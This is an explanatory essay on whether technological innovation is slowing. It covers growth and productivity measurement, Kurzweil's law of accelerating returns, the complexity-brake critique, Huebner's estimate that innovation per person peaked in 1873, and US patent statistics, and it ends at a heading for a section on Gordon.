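# Evidence of Slowing Innovation and the Case Against Accelerating Returns

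## How innovation and growth are measured

Economists and technology writers disagree about whether technological progress is speeding up or slowing down. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that it speeds up according to a regular law, because each stage of technology supplies the tools for building the next. Other researchers have examined data and reported a decline of some kind. The physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, compared the number of important inventions with the world's population. The economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen looked at the growth of American living standards. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of technology with research effort.

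Much of the disagreement comes from measurement. The two sides often measure different quantities, or divide the same quantity by different things, and they use words like "exponential" and "accelerating" inconsistently.

### Linear, exponential and explosive growth

Suppose some quantity, such as the output of an economy or the speed of a computer, starts at 100. Under linear growth, it gains the same amount every year. Under exponential growth, it gains the same percentage every year. Under explosive growth, the percentage keeps rising. In the table, all three gain 10 in the first year, so nobody could tell them apart at that point.

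| Year | Linear | Exponential | Explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 (+10%) | 110 (+10%) | 110 (+10%) |
| 2 | 120 (+9.1%) | 121 (+10%) | 132 (+20%) |
| 3 | 130 (+8.3%) | 133 (+10%) | 172 (+30%) |
| 4 | 140 (+7.7%) | 146 (+10%) | 240 (+40%) |
| 5 | 150 (+7.1%) | 161 (+10%) | 360 (+50%) |

An economy that grows by 2% every year is growing exponentially. Starting from 100, it adds 2 in the first year. After 35 years it has doubled and adds 4 a year. In everyday speech, these increasing yearly gains are acceleration. But when economists ask whether growth is accelerating, they mean whether the growth rate is rising, so constant 2% growth doesn't count.

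Kurzweil defines exponential growth in the usual way, as multiplication by a constant factor in each unit of time. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If "rate" means the amount of progress made in a year, this is ordinary exponential growth of about 7% a year. He also makes a stronger claim, that growth is "double" exponential, with the growth rate itself growing exponentially. Only this stronger claim describes explosive growth in the sense used in the table.

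Incomes cannot always have grown at their modern rate. The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* reproduces a calculation by the economist Paul Romer, who took an income of $40,000 per head in the year 2000 and ran 2% annual growth backward for 1,000 years. The result was a hundredth of a cent, far too little to keep anyone alive. The growth rate must therefore have risen at some point in the last thousand years, though the calculation does not show whether it is still rising.

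One equation covers all three kinds of growth. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

Ȧ = k × Aʳ

where A is the quantity, Ȧ is the amount it gains per unit of time, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly the gain depends on the level already reached. With r = 0 the level makes no difference and growth is linear. With r = 1 the gain is proportional to the level, which gives exponential growth. With r above 1, doubling the level more than doubles the gain, so the percentage rate climbs as A climbs.

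When r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains in A rise while its percentage growth rate falls. At r = ½, for instance, A grows roughly with the square of time. Such growth can correctly be described as accelerating in absolute terms and slowing in percentage terms.

For any r above 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord points out that explosive growth does not have to end in a singularity. A quantity that grows by 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on, roughly follows the curve e^(0.05t²), which overtakes every exponential but is finite on every date. Kurzweil uses "Singularity" more loosely, to mean a period of extraordinarily fast but finite growth. Economists also call explosive growth super-exponential, and the review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses both terms.

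### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

The usual yardsticks for a whole economy are two measures of productivity. One is labor productivity, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines as output per hour worked. The Bureau divides real output, which is output adjusted for price changes, by the hours of everyone who worked to produce it. Labor productivity rises when technology improves, but also when workers become more skilled or their employer buys more machines.

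Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to combined labor and capital, so it accounts for machines as well as hours of work. TFP growth is the part of output growth that added inputs do not explain. Older papers call it multifactor productivity. Hours of work and pieces of equipment have no common unit, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics converts each input to a growth rate and weights it by its share of total cost.

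The method goes back to the economist Robert Solow, who in 1957 started from a production function, an equation that gives output from inputs:

Q = A × f(K, L)

Here Q is output, K is capital, L is labor, and A stands for the state of technology, which multiplies whatever the inputs can produce. With a little calculus this becomes a rule about growth rates:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × labor growth)

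The two shares add up to 1. They can serve as weights because, in a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output.

For example, an economy's output might grow by 3% while capital, with a one-third share, grows by 4% and labor, with a two-thirds share, grows by 1%. Capital then contributes 1.33 percentage points of growth (a third of 4) and labor contributes 0.67 (two-thirds of 1), for a total of 2. The remaining 1 percentage point is TFP growth.

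Labor productivity in the same economy grows faster than TFP. Output is up 3% and hours are up 1% (assuming no change in workers' skills), so output per hour is up about 2%. Capital grew 3 points faster than hours and has a weight of one third, so added equipment accounts for 1 point of that gain. TFP accounts for the other point. Two commentators can therefore correctly report productivity growth of 2% and 1% for the same country in the same year, if one is using labor productivity and the other TFP.

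Official figures have the same form. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), which covers American private business outside farming, output grew by 2.6%, capital by 2.7% and labor by 1.1%. Combined inputs grew by 1.7%. Subtracting that from output growth gives 0.9%, but the published figure for TFP growth is 0.8% because of rounding. These figures imply a capital weight of a little over a third, so the shares in the worked example are realistic.

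Solow's first application of the method explains why economists rely so heavily on TFP. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* recounts that he applied it to the United States from 1909 to 1949, when output per worker more than doubled while capital per worker grew by only about 30%. Solow credited 87.5% of the rise in output per worker to technical factors and the remaining 12.5% to capital. The theory also implies that a rising A can raise living standards indefinitely, while extra capital alone cannot. A worker with one machine gains a lot from a second but very little from a tenth, and eventually the upkeep of the machines absorbs whatever the newest one adds.

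TFP is a remainder, so it includes everything that raises output without counting as an input. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to more productive uses alongside new technology. The formula also assumes perfect competition and that doubling all inputs doubles output. TFP leaves out some innovation because the Bureau counts research and software as capital, so part of what firms gain from the innovation they pay for is attributed to inputs. The Bureau's business-sector figures also exclude government, households and nonprofit institutions. Statisticians estimate the output of these sectors mainly from what their workers earn, a method that tends to show little or no productivity growth regardless of how productivity actually changes.

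TFP growth in a single year is an especially unreliable measure of innovation. According to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data page of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, TFP rose by 3.9% in 2021 and fell by 1.1% in 2022. TFP also changes with demand, so the 2022 fall does not mean that American businesses' technology got worse. When demand is strong, firms work their existing people and machines harder, output rises faster than measured inputs, and the difference counts as TFP. Some economists therefore use utilization-adjusted TFP, which removes this effect.

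### Inventions, patents, researchers and chips

TFP is a long way from the laboratory, and several researchers have tried to measure innovation more directly.

One way to measure innovation is to count the entries for each year in a historical list of important inventions and discoveries. Huebner divides this count by world population and calls the result the rate of innovation. He concedes that deciding which events are important is subjective, but argues that the count is still useful if the list's compilers apply the same standard throughout. That consistency is hard to achieve in a list that runs from the Middle Ages to the space shuttle.

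Huebner measures innovation by patents per head, dividing the number of patents granted each year to US residents by the US population. Patent office records give an exact count, but a patent on a minor improvement to a hinge counts as much as a patent on the transistor.

Research productivity compares results with effort. Bloom and colleagues start from a relation that appears in many models of growth:

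growth = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate of ideas divided by the effective number of researchers. The growth rate can be that of TFP, crop yields or any other measurable result of research. To get the effective number of researchers, economists divide research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so the measure includes laboratories and equipment as well as people. If TFP grows by 1% a year with one million researchers and later grows at the same rate with two million, research productivity has halved.

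Another option is to measure the performance of a single technology, such as computer chips. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to minimize the cost of each component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging but makes the chip more likely to be defective, so at any given time the cost per component is lowest at some number in between. That number was about 50 in 1965, and Moore observed that it had roughly doubled each year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He based the forecast on a line through only five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, a Computer History Museum page on the forecast's origin.

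Moore's law, as Moore revised it in 1975, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is about 41% a year, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth, because the percentage stays the same. The law describes what chip makers have achieved and is not a law of nature, though they have used it as a target when planning their research.

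Kurzweil prefers to measure progress in computing by inflation-adjusted calculations per second per dollar rather than by transistor counts, because computers get faster through better circuit design as well as smaller transistors. His measure also extends back to mechanical calculators, which had no transistors.

### What to divide by

Every one of these yardsticks has a numerator, the thing that grows, and a denominator, the thing it is divided by. Both are choices.

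The main choice for the numerator is between percentages and amounts. Researchers who add 10 units to a technology every year, as in the linear column of the table, produce smaller and smaller percentage gains. If their number stays constant, research productivity measured in percentages falls by definition, even though each researcher contributes as much as before. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raised this objection to the study by Bloom and colleagues, asking why percentage growth should be the benchmark. A reasonable answer is that living standards have long grown by percentages and economists want to know what sustains that growth. But the choice depends on what one wants to explain, and an engineer may care more about the number of units added.

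The choice of denominator can matter even more. Suppose a list of inventions shows twice as many per year in 2000 as in 1900. The doubling is hypothetical, but the population and income figures here are the historical estimates Huebner uses. World population grew from 1.6 billion to 6.1 billion over the century, a factor of 3.77, so innovation per person fell by nearly half. Huebner also considers dividing by world income per head, which rose by a factor of 9.62, and that puts innovation in 2000 at about a fifth of its 1900 level. Income per head is an odd divisor for a world total, and total world income would be more natural for comparing inventions with resources. Total income grew about 36-fold, so inventions relative to income fell by about 94%.

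Dividing the number of inventions by different quantities measures different things. Inventions per year measure the pace that someone living at the time would notice. Inventions per person measure how inventive the average person is, including infants, subsistence farmers and everyone else who never had the chance to invent anything. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Theodore Modis, 2005) addresses this problem by discussing the changing share of the world's population that produces innovations. Huebner saw the problem too, and partly for that reason he added the patent series, which compares American patents with the American population only. Dividing by the number of researchers comes closer to measuring how hard new ideas are to find, and dividing by money comes closer to measuring what a government or company gets for its research budget.

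Huebner and Bloom's team measure progress per person or per unit of research effort, while Kurzweil mostly measures progress per year or computing power per dollar, so some of their conclusions can be true together. Gordon and Cowen look at growth per year, as Kurzweil does, but still report a slowdown. They measure how well Americans live, whereas his best data measure how fast computers calculate.

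## The case for accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that progress speeds up because people use each generation of tools to design the next. *Understanding the Accelerating Rate of Change* (Kurzweil, 2003) gives the example of computers. Engineers designed the first ones with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers. By 2003 a designer could specify a few high-level parameters and leave software to work out a dozen layers of detail. Better tools shorten the wait for the next improvement, even if the engineers are no cleverer than before.

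In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil also describes a feedback loop in which companies and investors put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. He argues that better tools alone would produce exponential growth, and that growing investment makes the growth rate itself rise.

Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. A method typically follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as it nears its limits. Kurzweil calls a switch to a fundamentally different method a paradigm shift, and he argues that these shifts keep overall growth exponential. Computing is his best case. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The trend continued through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law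 covers only the last of these. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

Kurzweil also extends the pattern back to the origin of life. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Early tools took tens of thousands of years, and by the year 1000 a paradigm shift took only a century or two. This timeline is weaker evidence than the computing data, because the intervals depend on which events he includes. People remember recent events in finer detail, so the gaps would tend to shrink toward the present even if the pace had been constant.

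Kurzweil does not forecast from such lists. After the journalist Kevin Drum extended one of Kurzweil's milestone charts, Kurzweil (2006) called the extension invalid in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* and wrote that the charts show only that acceleration has happened. He accepts extrapolation from a series like computing power per dollar, plotted against calendar time, but only after checking that new methods are available to continue the trend.

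### The equations

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model of computing. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. In the notation of Ord's equation, the model is:

V = c₁ × W

Ẇ = c₂ × V

The first line makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes the pace of learning proportional to computing power. Putting the first into the second gives

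Ẇ = c₁c₂ × W

which is Ord's equation with r = 1, or ordinary exponential growth.

The argument depends almost entirely on that value of r, which means that doubling engineers' knowledge exactly doubles the speed at which they learn more. Kurzweil assumes this value rather than estimating it. He calls the first line conservative because separate innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. If computing power rose with the square of knowledge, r would be 2 and growth would be explosive.

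But the assumption could also be too generous. Suppose the easy discoveries come first, so that doubling knowledge raises the pace of learning by only 41%. Then r is ½, and the percentage growth rate of knowledge keeps falling, even though better tools still help. Kurzweil shows convincingly that feedback exists, but that is not enough to show that growth is exponential. The model also leaves out researchers, laboratories, and the time it takes to build factories.

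To get a rising growth rate, Kurzweil adds spending on computation, N, which he assumes grows exponentially:

Ẇ = c₂ × N × V

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂ × N, so it rises in proportion to spending. The solution printed in the essay doesn't match these equations. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², and its growth rate rises linearly. The correct solution is the double exponential he wanted.

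This version has the same form as the relation Bloom and colleagues use, with spending in place of researchers. Kurzweil in effect assumes that research productivity is constant, so evidence that it is falling would count directly against his model.

Finally, he fits a curve to the twentieth-century machines. With T as the number of years since 1900, it is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^(T/100) − 11)

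The curve implies growth of about 18% a year in 1900 and 78% a year in 2000. If it is extended forward, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023. Kurzweil estimates that capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000. It follows from his estimate that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles about every decade. Let the rate in 2000 be one year of progress per calendar year. The rate is then 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting every decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives

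10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The same method reproduces his claim that a century's worth of progress would take 25 calendar years, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100.

This way of counting overstates the total because it applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the century brings about 14,800 years of progress, and the first 100 of those years take 30 calendar years. The doubling time matters far more, since the total drops to about 900 years if the rate doubles every 20 years instead of every 10.

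The forecast requires only ordinary exponential growth. Its main difficulty is that nobody has defined a year of progress in technology as a whole, whereas calculations per second can be counted. The ten-year doubling is based on Kurzweil's interpretation of how long paradigm shifts have taken.

### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the mechanism and still expects the Singularity, in the same finite sense, around 2045. He also expects new technologies to continue the trend once transistors reach their physical limits.

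Kurzweil has narrowed his law of accelerating returns since 2001, when he applied it to "all of technology" and to any evolutionary process. In the introduction to *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he describes it as a law about information technologies, which he says become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design.

He reports there that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. That is growth of about 68% a year, or a doubling every 16 months. But the curve he fitted in 2001 implied a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period. The comparison is rough, since the newer series tracks the best machine available and the older one tracked well-known machines. Even so, his figures suggest that computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially, but that the growth rate did not rise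 as he had predicted.

### Three claims in one law

People who argue about accelerating returns often conflate three claims: that individual information technologies improve exponentially, that technology as a whole does, and that the economy will accelerate. Whether one is true doesn't settle whether the others are, and different evidence counts against each.

The claim about individual information technologies has the best support. Besides computing, Kurzweil's 2024 book cites the cost of sequencing a human genome, which had by then fallen about 99.997% since 2005. His theory allows for pauses between one method and the next, so a slow year or two would not refute it. But the claim can be refuted only if there is some limit on how long a pause can last. A fair test would be whether the doubling time lengthens for a decade or more with no new technology restoring the old pace.

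Important fields that stay flat for decades would count against Kurzweil's claim of accelerating returns across technology as a whole. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* gives transport as an example and objects that his cases look cherry-picked. Kurzweil could answer that other fields will accelerate as they come to depend on information. In the 2003 interview, he expected nanotechnology to be mainstream by the 2020s and to turn information into any physical product. Industries that have used computers heavily for a long time and still improve slowly would therefore be stronger evidence against him. A fall in the number of major innovations per year, across all fields, would also count against him.

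The claim about the economy is the easiest to check. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the underlying growth rate would continue to double about every decade. In *Kurzweilomics* (2005), the economist Arnold Kling reasoned that if innovation drives productivity and the rate of innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should double too. Starting from 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, it would be 7% in the decade to 2015 and 14% in the decade to 2025. By 2025, output per worker would be more than seven times its 2005 level, and an average income of $35,000 would have grown to more than $250,000.

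That seemed more plausible in 2005 than it does now. American productivity growth had averaged over 3% in the late 1990s and around 3.8% from 2001 to 2004, and Kling thought the data were reasonably consistent with a speed-up, but it didn't last. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, compared annual growth in total American output from 2002 to 2024 with the 3.5% that Kurzweil had said the economy could exceed. Growth was above 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, and 2021 was a rebound from the pandemic recession.

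As FAI also reports, Kurzweil acknowledges in the 2024 book that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s, but argues that the statistics leave out most of the value of free digital products. If he is right, people are better off than the statistics measure, but his forecast is also much harder to test, because weak growth figures no longer count against it.

### The complexity brake

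Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil in an October 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, "The Singularity Isn't Near". They argued mainly that running existing programs on faster machines would not produce human-level intelligence, so somebody would have to write far better programs. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, an outline by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, lists the routes they considered: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating it, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone could duplicate the brain without understanding it, because a programmer could not simulate a brain from its wiring diagram alone, just as they could not simulate a bird's flight from an anatomical diagram.

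Allen and Greaves expected understanding of the brain to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge to describe it and must keep expanding their theories. A computer's memory contains billions of identical transistors, so an engineer who understands one understands them all. In the brain, by contrast, evolution has shaped each structure for its own job, and researchers find more variation the closer they look. Allen and Greaves also thought that breakthroughs arrive too irregularly to follow a schedule. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, suggested that the same brake affects research on cancer and macroeconomics.

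In Kurzweil's equations, this rising difficulty lowers r. Knowledge still helps researchers learn more, but the remaining problems are harder, which offsets part of the benefit. Gwern quotes an example from the writer Ramez Naam. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The example is flawed, since by the same rule the team could not have built that AI, but it does show how feedback can die out when difficulty grows faster than ability.

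Kurzweil replied within about a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the 2005 book. One of those arguments, which he had also summarized in his 2006 response, is that the brain's design is much simpler than the finished brain. The design is in the genome, which by his estimate holds only 30 to 100 million bytes after compression, while a full description of one adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes. On this argument, most of the variation that Allen and Greaves found daunting must come from repeated patterns, chance and experience, and engineers would not need to copy it piece by piece.

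The genome does limit how long the brain's instructions can be. It is weaker evidence about how hard they are to understand, because a short program can behave in ways that are very difficult to work out. Kurzweil had a more general answer to the complexity brake in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of short contributions, where he wrote that a new theory can reduce complexity by uniting ideas that had seemed unrelated. Newton's laws did this for the motion of planets and falling objects. Neither side offered measurements of whether such simplifications come often enough to offset growing specialization.

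Allen and Greaves were largely wrong about software. Developers didn't need a deep scientific understanding of human thought to build language models that can write essays and computer code and pass bar exams. They also didn't reverse-engineer the brain, the approach Kurzweil had emphasized, though he had always allowed for other routes. This success doesn't refute the complexity brake, which is a claim about how much effort each further advance takes, because developers used rapidly growing amounts of money and computing power to build the models.

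## Huebner's estimate that innovation per person peaked in 1873

Kurzweil expects each generation of technology to speed up the next. Huebner looked for that pattern in a published chronology of inventions. He reasoned that if technology had no limit, people would have ever more to build on, and the number of innovations per person would rise exponentially. If there were a limit, that number would rise, peak and then fall toward zero.

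Huebner's limit on innovation is economic. A canal across the continental United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic is physically possible, but it would never be profitable. He expects inventors to run out of things worth making before they reach the limits set by physics.

Huebner's main source was *The History of Science and Technology* (2004) by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, which lists 8,583 events. He used the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages and divided the number in each year by world population. The ten-year averages of this rate were highest around 1845 and declined through the twentieth century. The twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew faster.

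### The fitted curve

With a constant population, Huebner expected innovations per person to follow an ordinary bell curve. He assumed that a larger population makes the bell taller and narrower. His best fit to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003 was

r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions, t is the year, and exp means e raised to the power in the parentheses. The first part sets the height of the bell curve. The exp part equals 1 in 1832 and shrinks toward zero on either side. Population growth kept raising that height after 1832, so the curve peaks in 1873.

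In 1873 the world population was about 1.3 billion, and 1.3^0.3078 is 1.084. That was 41 years after 1832, so the exponential factor is exp(−0.00001732 × (41 × 1.084)²), or 0.966. Multiplying 15.11 by 1.084 and 0.966 gives 15.8 events per billion people. In 2000, 168 years after 1832, the population was 6.1 billion, the exponential factor is only 0.226, and the result is 6.0.

The formula gives these values for other years:

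| Year | Population (billions) | Events per billion people | Events in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 25 |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 13.1 | 33 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9.3 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 36 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 23 |

Between 1873 and 2000, innovation per person fell by more than 60% while the number of events per year rose by about three-quarters. The 1873 date is only approximate, because the curve is almost flat from 1850 to 1900. The last column shows a bolder result. According to the formula, the total number of innovations per year also began to fall around 1980, and by 2024 it was lower than in 1900.

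Huebner's forecast for 2024 attracted the most attention, because that is when the curve drops below three events a year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. Adler (2005) reported in the *New Scientist* article *Entering a dark age of innovation* that Huebner was not predicting a new dark age. That rate amounts to about 24 events a year in a population of 8 billion, but only about one a year in the much smaller medieval population.

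### From the curve to "85% of the limit"

Multiplying r by P gives the number of events in a year. Huebner added these up over all past and future years. The curve never reaches zero, but it falls fast enough that the sum is finite. He calls this sum the economic limit of technology, and the level of technology in any year is the share of it reached by then. That share is 85% in 2004, 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

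If the roughly 7,200 events so far are 85% of the total, the limit is about 8,500, which leaves only about 1,300 innovations of similar importance still to be made. Huebner told Adler that technology is like a tree whose trunk and main branches are fields such as transportation and energy. He thought people had found most of the main branches and were filling in twigs and leaves.

Huebner's data count against the idea that innovation per person has grown exponentially. They cannot show that innovation has a limit, because the area under any bell curve is finite, so fitting one produces a limit whatever the data. The remaining 15% depends entirely on the shape of the curve after 2003, where Huebner had no data. If innovations had continued at 36 a year, innovation per person would still have fallen as the population grew, but the total number of innovations would pass Huebner's limit around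 2040 and keep rising.

Huebner also fitted an exponential curve, growing about 0.7% a year, to the level of technology between 1453 and 1873. Extended 131 years to 2004, this curve, which has no limit, gives a level of 90%, compared with 85% for the bell curve, which has one. The two curves differ more in events per year. For 2000, the exponential curve implies about 52 and the bell curve 36. That gap is evidence of a slowdown, but a slowdown can continue indefinitely without reaching a limit.

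The formula also has the odd consequence that the total number of inventions depends on population. With a constant population of any size, the area under the bell is about 6,400 events per billion people, so a world of two billion would eventually make twice as many inventions as a world of one billion. If technology itself set the limit, both worlds would end up with the same inventions, and the larger one would get there sooner. A larger market might make more inventions worth developing, but Huebner does not argue this, and the exact doubling comes from the type of curve he chose.

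The physicist Theodore Modis also believes that technological change has a limit, but he told Adler that the rate of change was then at its peak, with as much change ahead as behind. That would put the world at 50% of the limit, compared with Huebner's estimate of 85%.

### American patents per head

Huebner found a similar rise and fall in patents granted to US residents per head of the US population. This series peaked in 1916, 43 years after his first series, and rose noticeably again in the 1990s, the last decade he plotted. He argued that it looked more like a bell curve than an exponential, and took it as further evidence of a limit.

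John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a nonprofit that studies technological change, replied that the upturn had continued. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reported that Smart had found, using newer data, that patents per head were at 95% of their early peak.

Official figures give a somewhat lower number. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008) lists all patents granted each year and those granted to foreign residents. Subtracting the foreign patents leaves 41,884 for 1916, when the country had 102 million people according to FRED's *National Population*. That is 411 patents per million Americans. The same calculation gives 155 for 1983 and 345 for 2001, which is 84% of the 1916 peak.

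But Smart was right about the direction. FRED's *U.S. Granted Patents* counts patents by where the first-named inventor lives and leaves out design patents, which the figures above include. Even without design patents, American inventors received about 423 patents per million people in 2013, more than in 1916. By 2019 the rate was about 509, 24% above the 1916 peak.

The rate has probably fallen since. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026), which counts patents by owner rather than inventor, shows that American owners received 179,000 in 2019 and 152,000 in 2024. In 2025 the number granted to American companies fell by another 5%, according to Digital Science's *ifi claims 2025 patent rankings*. If patents by American inventors fell by the same proportion, the 2025 rate was close to that of 1916. *The Surprising Headline of 2025* (Crouch, 2025) puts the Patent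 Office's total for 2025 at about 325,800, almost the same as in 2024, so the American share shrank.

The patent data no longer support Huebner's limit, because they fell by more than half and then rose past their old peak, which does not fit a bell curve. But they are weak evidence that Americans have become more inventive. The St. Louis Fed's *The Innovation Puzzle* (2024) notes that American inventors received 50% more patents per head in the 2000s than in the 1950s, which on its face suggests faster progress. However, ITIF's *Innovation Doesn’t Equal Productivity, and Patents Don’t Always Represent Innovation* (2025) points out that patenting and research spending rose over the previous 15 years while productivity growth was weak.

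Changes in the law also affect how many patents people seek and receive. Patent counts don't measure whether new patents are as original as old ones, so researchers use other measures for that. These problems apply to the fall after 1916 as much as to the later rise.

Kurzweil used the same Patent Office table for a chart, *U.S. Patents Granted*, but plotted the total on a logarithmic scale. That total includes patents granted to foreign inventors, whose share rose from 8% in 1916 to 49% in 2007. It is therefore a better measure of worldwide demand for American patents than of how inventive Americans are.

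### The choice of events

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner's list was arbitrary and had "no basis as a measure of innovation". Kurzweil's own charts of milestones have the same weakness. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, suggested tracking capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. Drexler added that some, but not all, of these had followed exponential trends.

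Huebner defended a consistent list as useful, but he also argued that his overcounted innovations in recent decades. Bunch and Hellemans include 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and most of those flights only repeated or improved on existing technology. Removing such entries would make the decline steeper. But the shuttle entries also suggest that the compilers did not apply one standard throughout, since few medieval inventions are likely to have 37 entries.

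Other lists give some support to the decline. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, a 2012 study by Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's series and an index based on Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*, which measured the importance of people in the arts and sciences partly by how much space encyclopedias give them. The correlation with an index based on Isaac Asimov's chronology of science was 0.853. However, two series that rise together for several centuries can correlate strongly even if they differ over the last few decades.

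A much larger list of innovations is evidence against Huebner's peak, at least for the United States. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to identify 54,079 technological innovations in English Wikipedia. They ended the list in 1999 so that editors would have had time to record the innovations. American innovations per person rose steadily for more than two centuries. In Britain they stagnated after the First Industrial Revolution, and in Germany and France they declined after the Second World War.

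The team compared its counts with patent applications and found no strong bias toward English-speaking countries. Wikipedia may still cover recent products more fully than old ones, which would bias the trend upward. Even so, the count rose steadily in the country that produced the most innovations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are generally running out of things to invent.

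### Who counts as a possible inventor

In a discussion the journal printed the same year, Modis read Huebner's result as a fall in the share of the world's people who produce innovations. A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in 1900 all inventors lived in rich countries, which had 500 million people and produced 25 innovations a year. With a world population of 1.6 billion, that is about 16 innovations per billion people. Suppose that by 2000 the rich countries had a billion people who were just as inventive, and so produced 50 innovations a year. World population had by then reached 6.1 billion, so the world rate would have fallen by about half, to 8 per billion, even though no one had become less inventive.

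Huebner's main answer to this problem was the American patent series, which has since risen again. Woodley gave a better answer by dividing the events listed by Bunch and Hellemans by the population of developed countries only. The Adam Smith Institute reports that the resulting index still correlated with Huebner's.

Huebner also argued that dividing by population understates the decline, because people now get far more education, which should make them more inventive. In the United States, inflation-adjusted education spending per person grew about sixfold between 1949–50 and 2001–02. This is a fair point about how much innovation society gets for its effort, but it does not show that inventions are running out.

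### Innovation inside machines

Smart accepted Huebner's finding but thought it missed a growing part of progress. He told Adler that more and more innovation happens "under the hood", in the computing that goes into designing a car, managing its supply chain and automating its production. Bailey's example is a Model T and a Toyota Prius. The two cars contain very different technology, but a chronology may record the automobile as one major invention.

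Huebner replied that it makes no difference whether people or machines do the innovating. If historians of technology don't notice an innovation, he said, it is probably minor. That is reasonable for a single improvement but not for thousands combined. Engineers made computers millions of times cheaper per calculation through a long series of improvements, most of which would look minor in a chronology. Steam engines and looms improved the same way, so hidden progress explains the decline Huebner found only if it has become a larger share of all progress. Smart believed that it had, but conceded that nobody was measuring it very well.

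In a review of Huebner's paper, Smart also suggested that demand for innovation may level off as people grow richer. Once they have adequate housing and transportation, they may care less about new technology and more about status, entertainment and personal growth. If so, innovation per person could fall even though many useful things remained to be invented.

### A limit of the human brain

Huebner also suggested another explanation for his data, that people might be approaching the limits of the human brain rather than the economic limit of technology. He wrote that people already receive far more information than they can process, so giving them more will not make them more inventive. If so, many valuable inventions may remain that are too hard for people to find unaided.

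He listed technologies that might then raise the rate of innovation again: tools that filter and prioritize information, improvements to the brain, genetically engineered organisms of high intelligence, and artificial intelligence. Since he counts innovations by machines as well as people, inventions made by AI would belong in his series. His forecasts of 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038 assume no such increase. If AI brought a lasting rise in major inventions per person, that would favor the brain's limits as the explanation for the decline. If far more intelligence went into research and major inventions still became rarer, an economic limit would look more likely.

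## Gordon's account of a one-time growth era, 1870–1970

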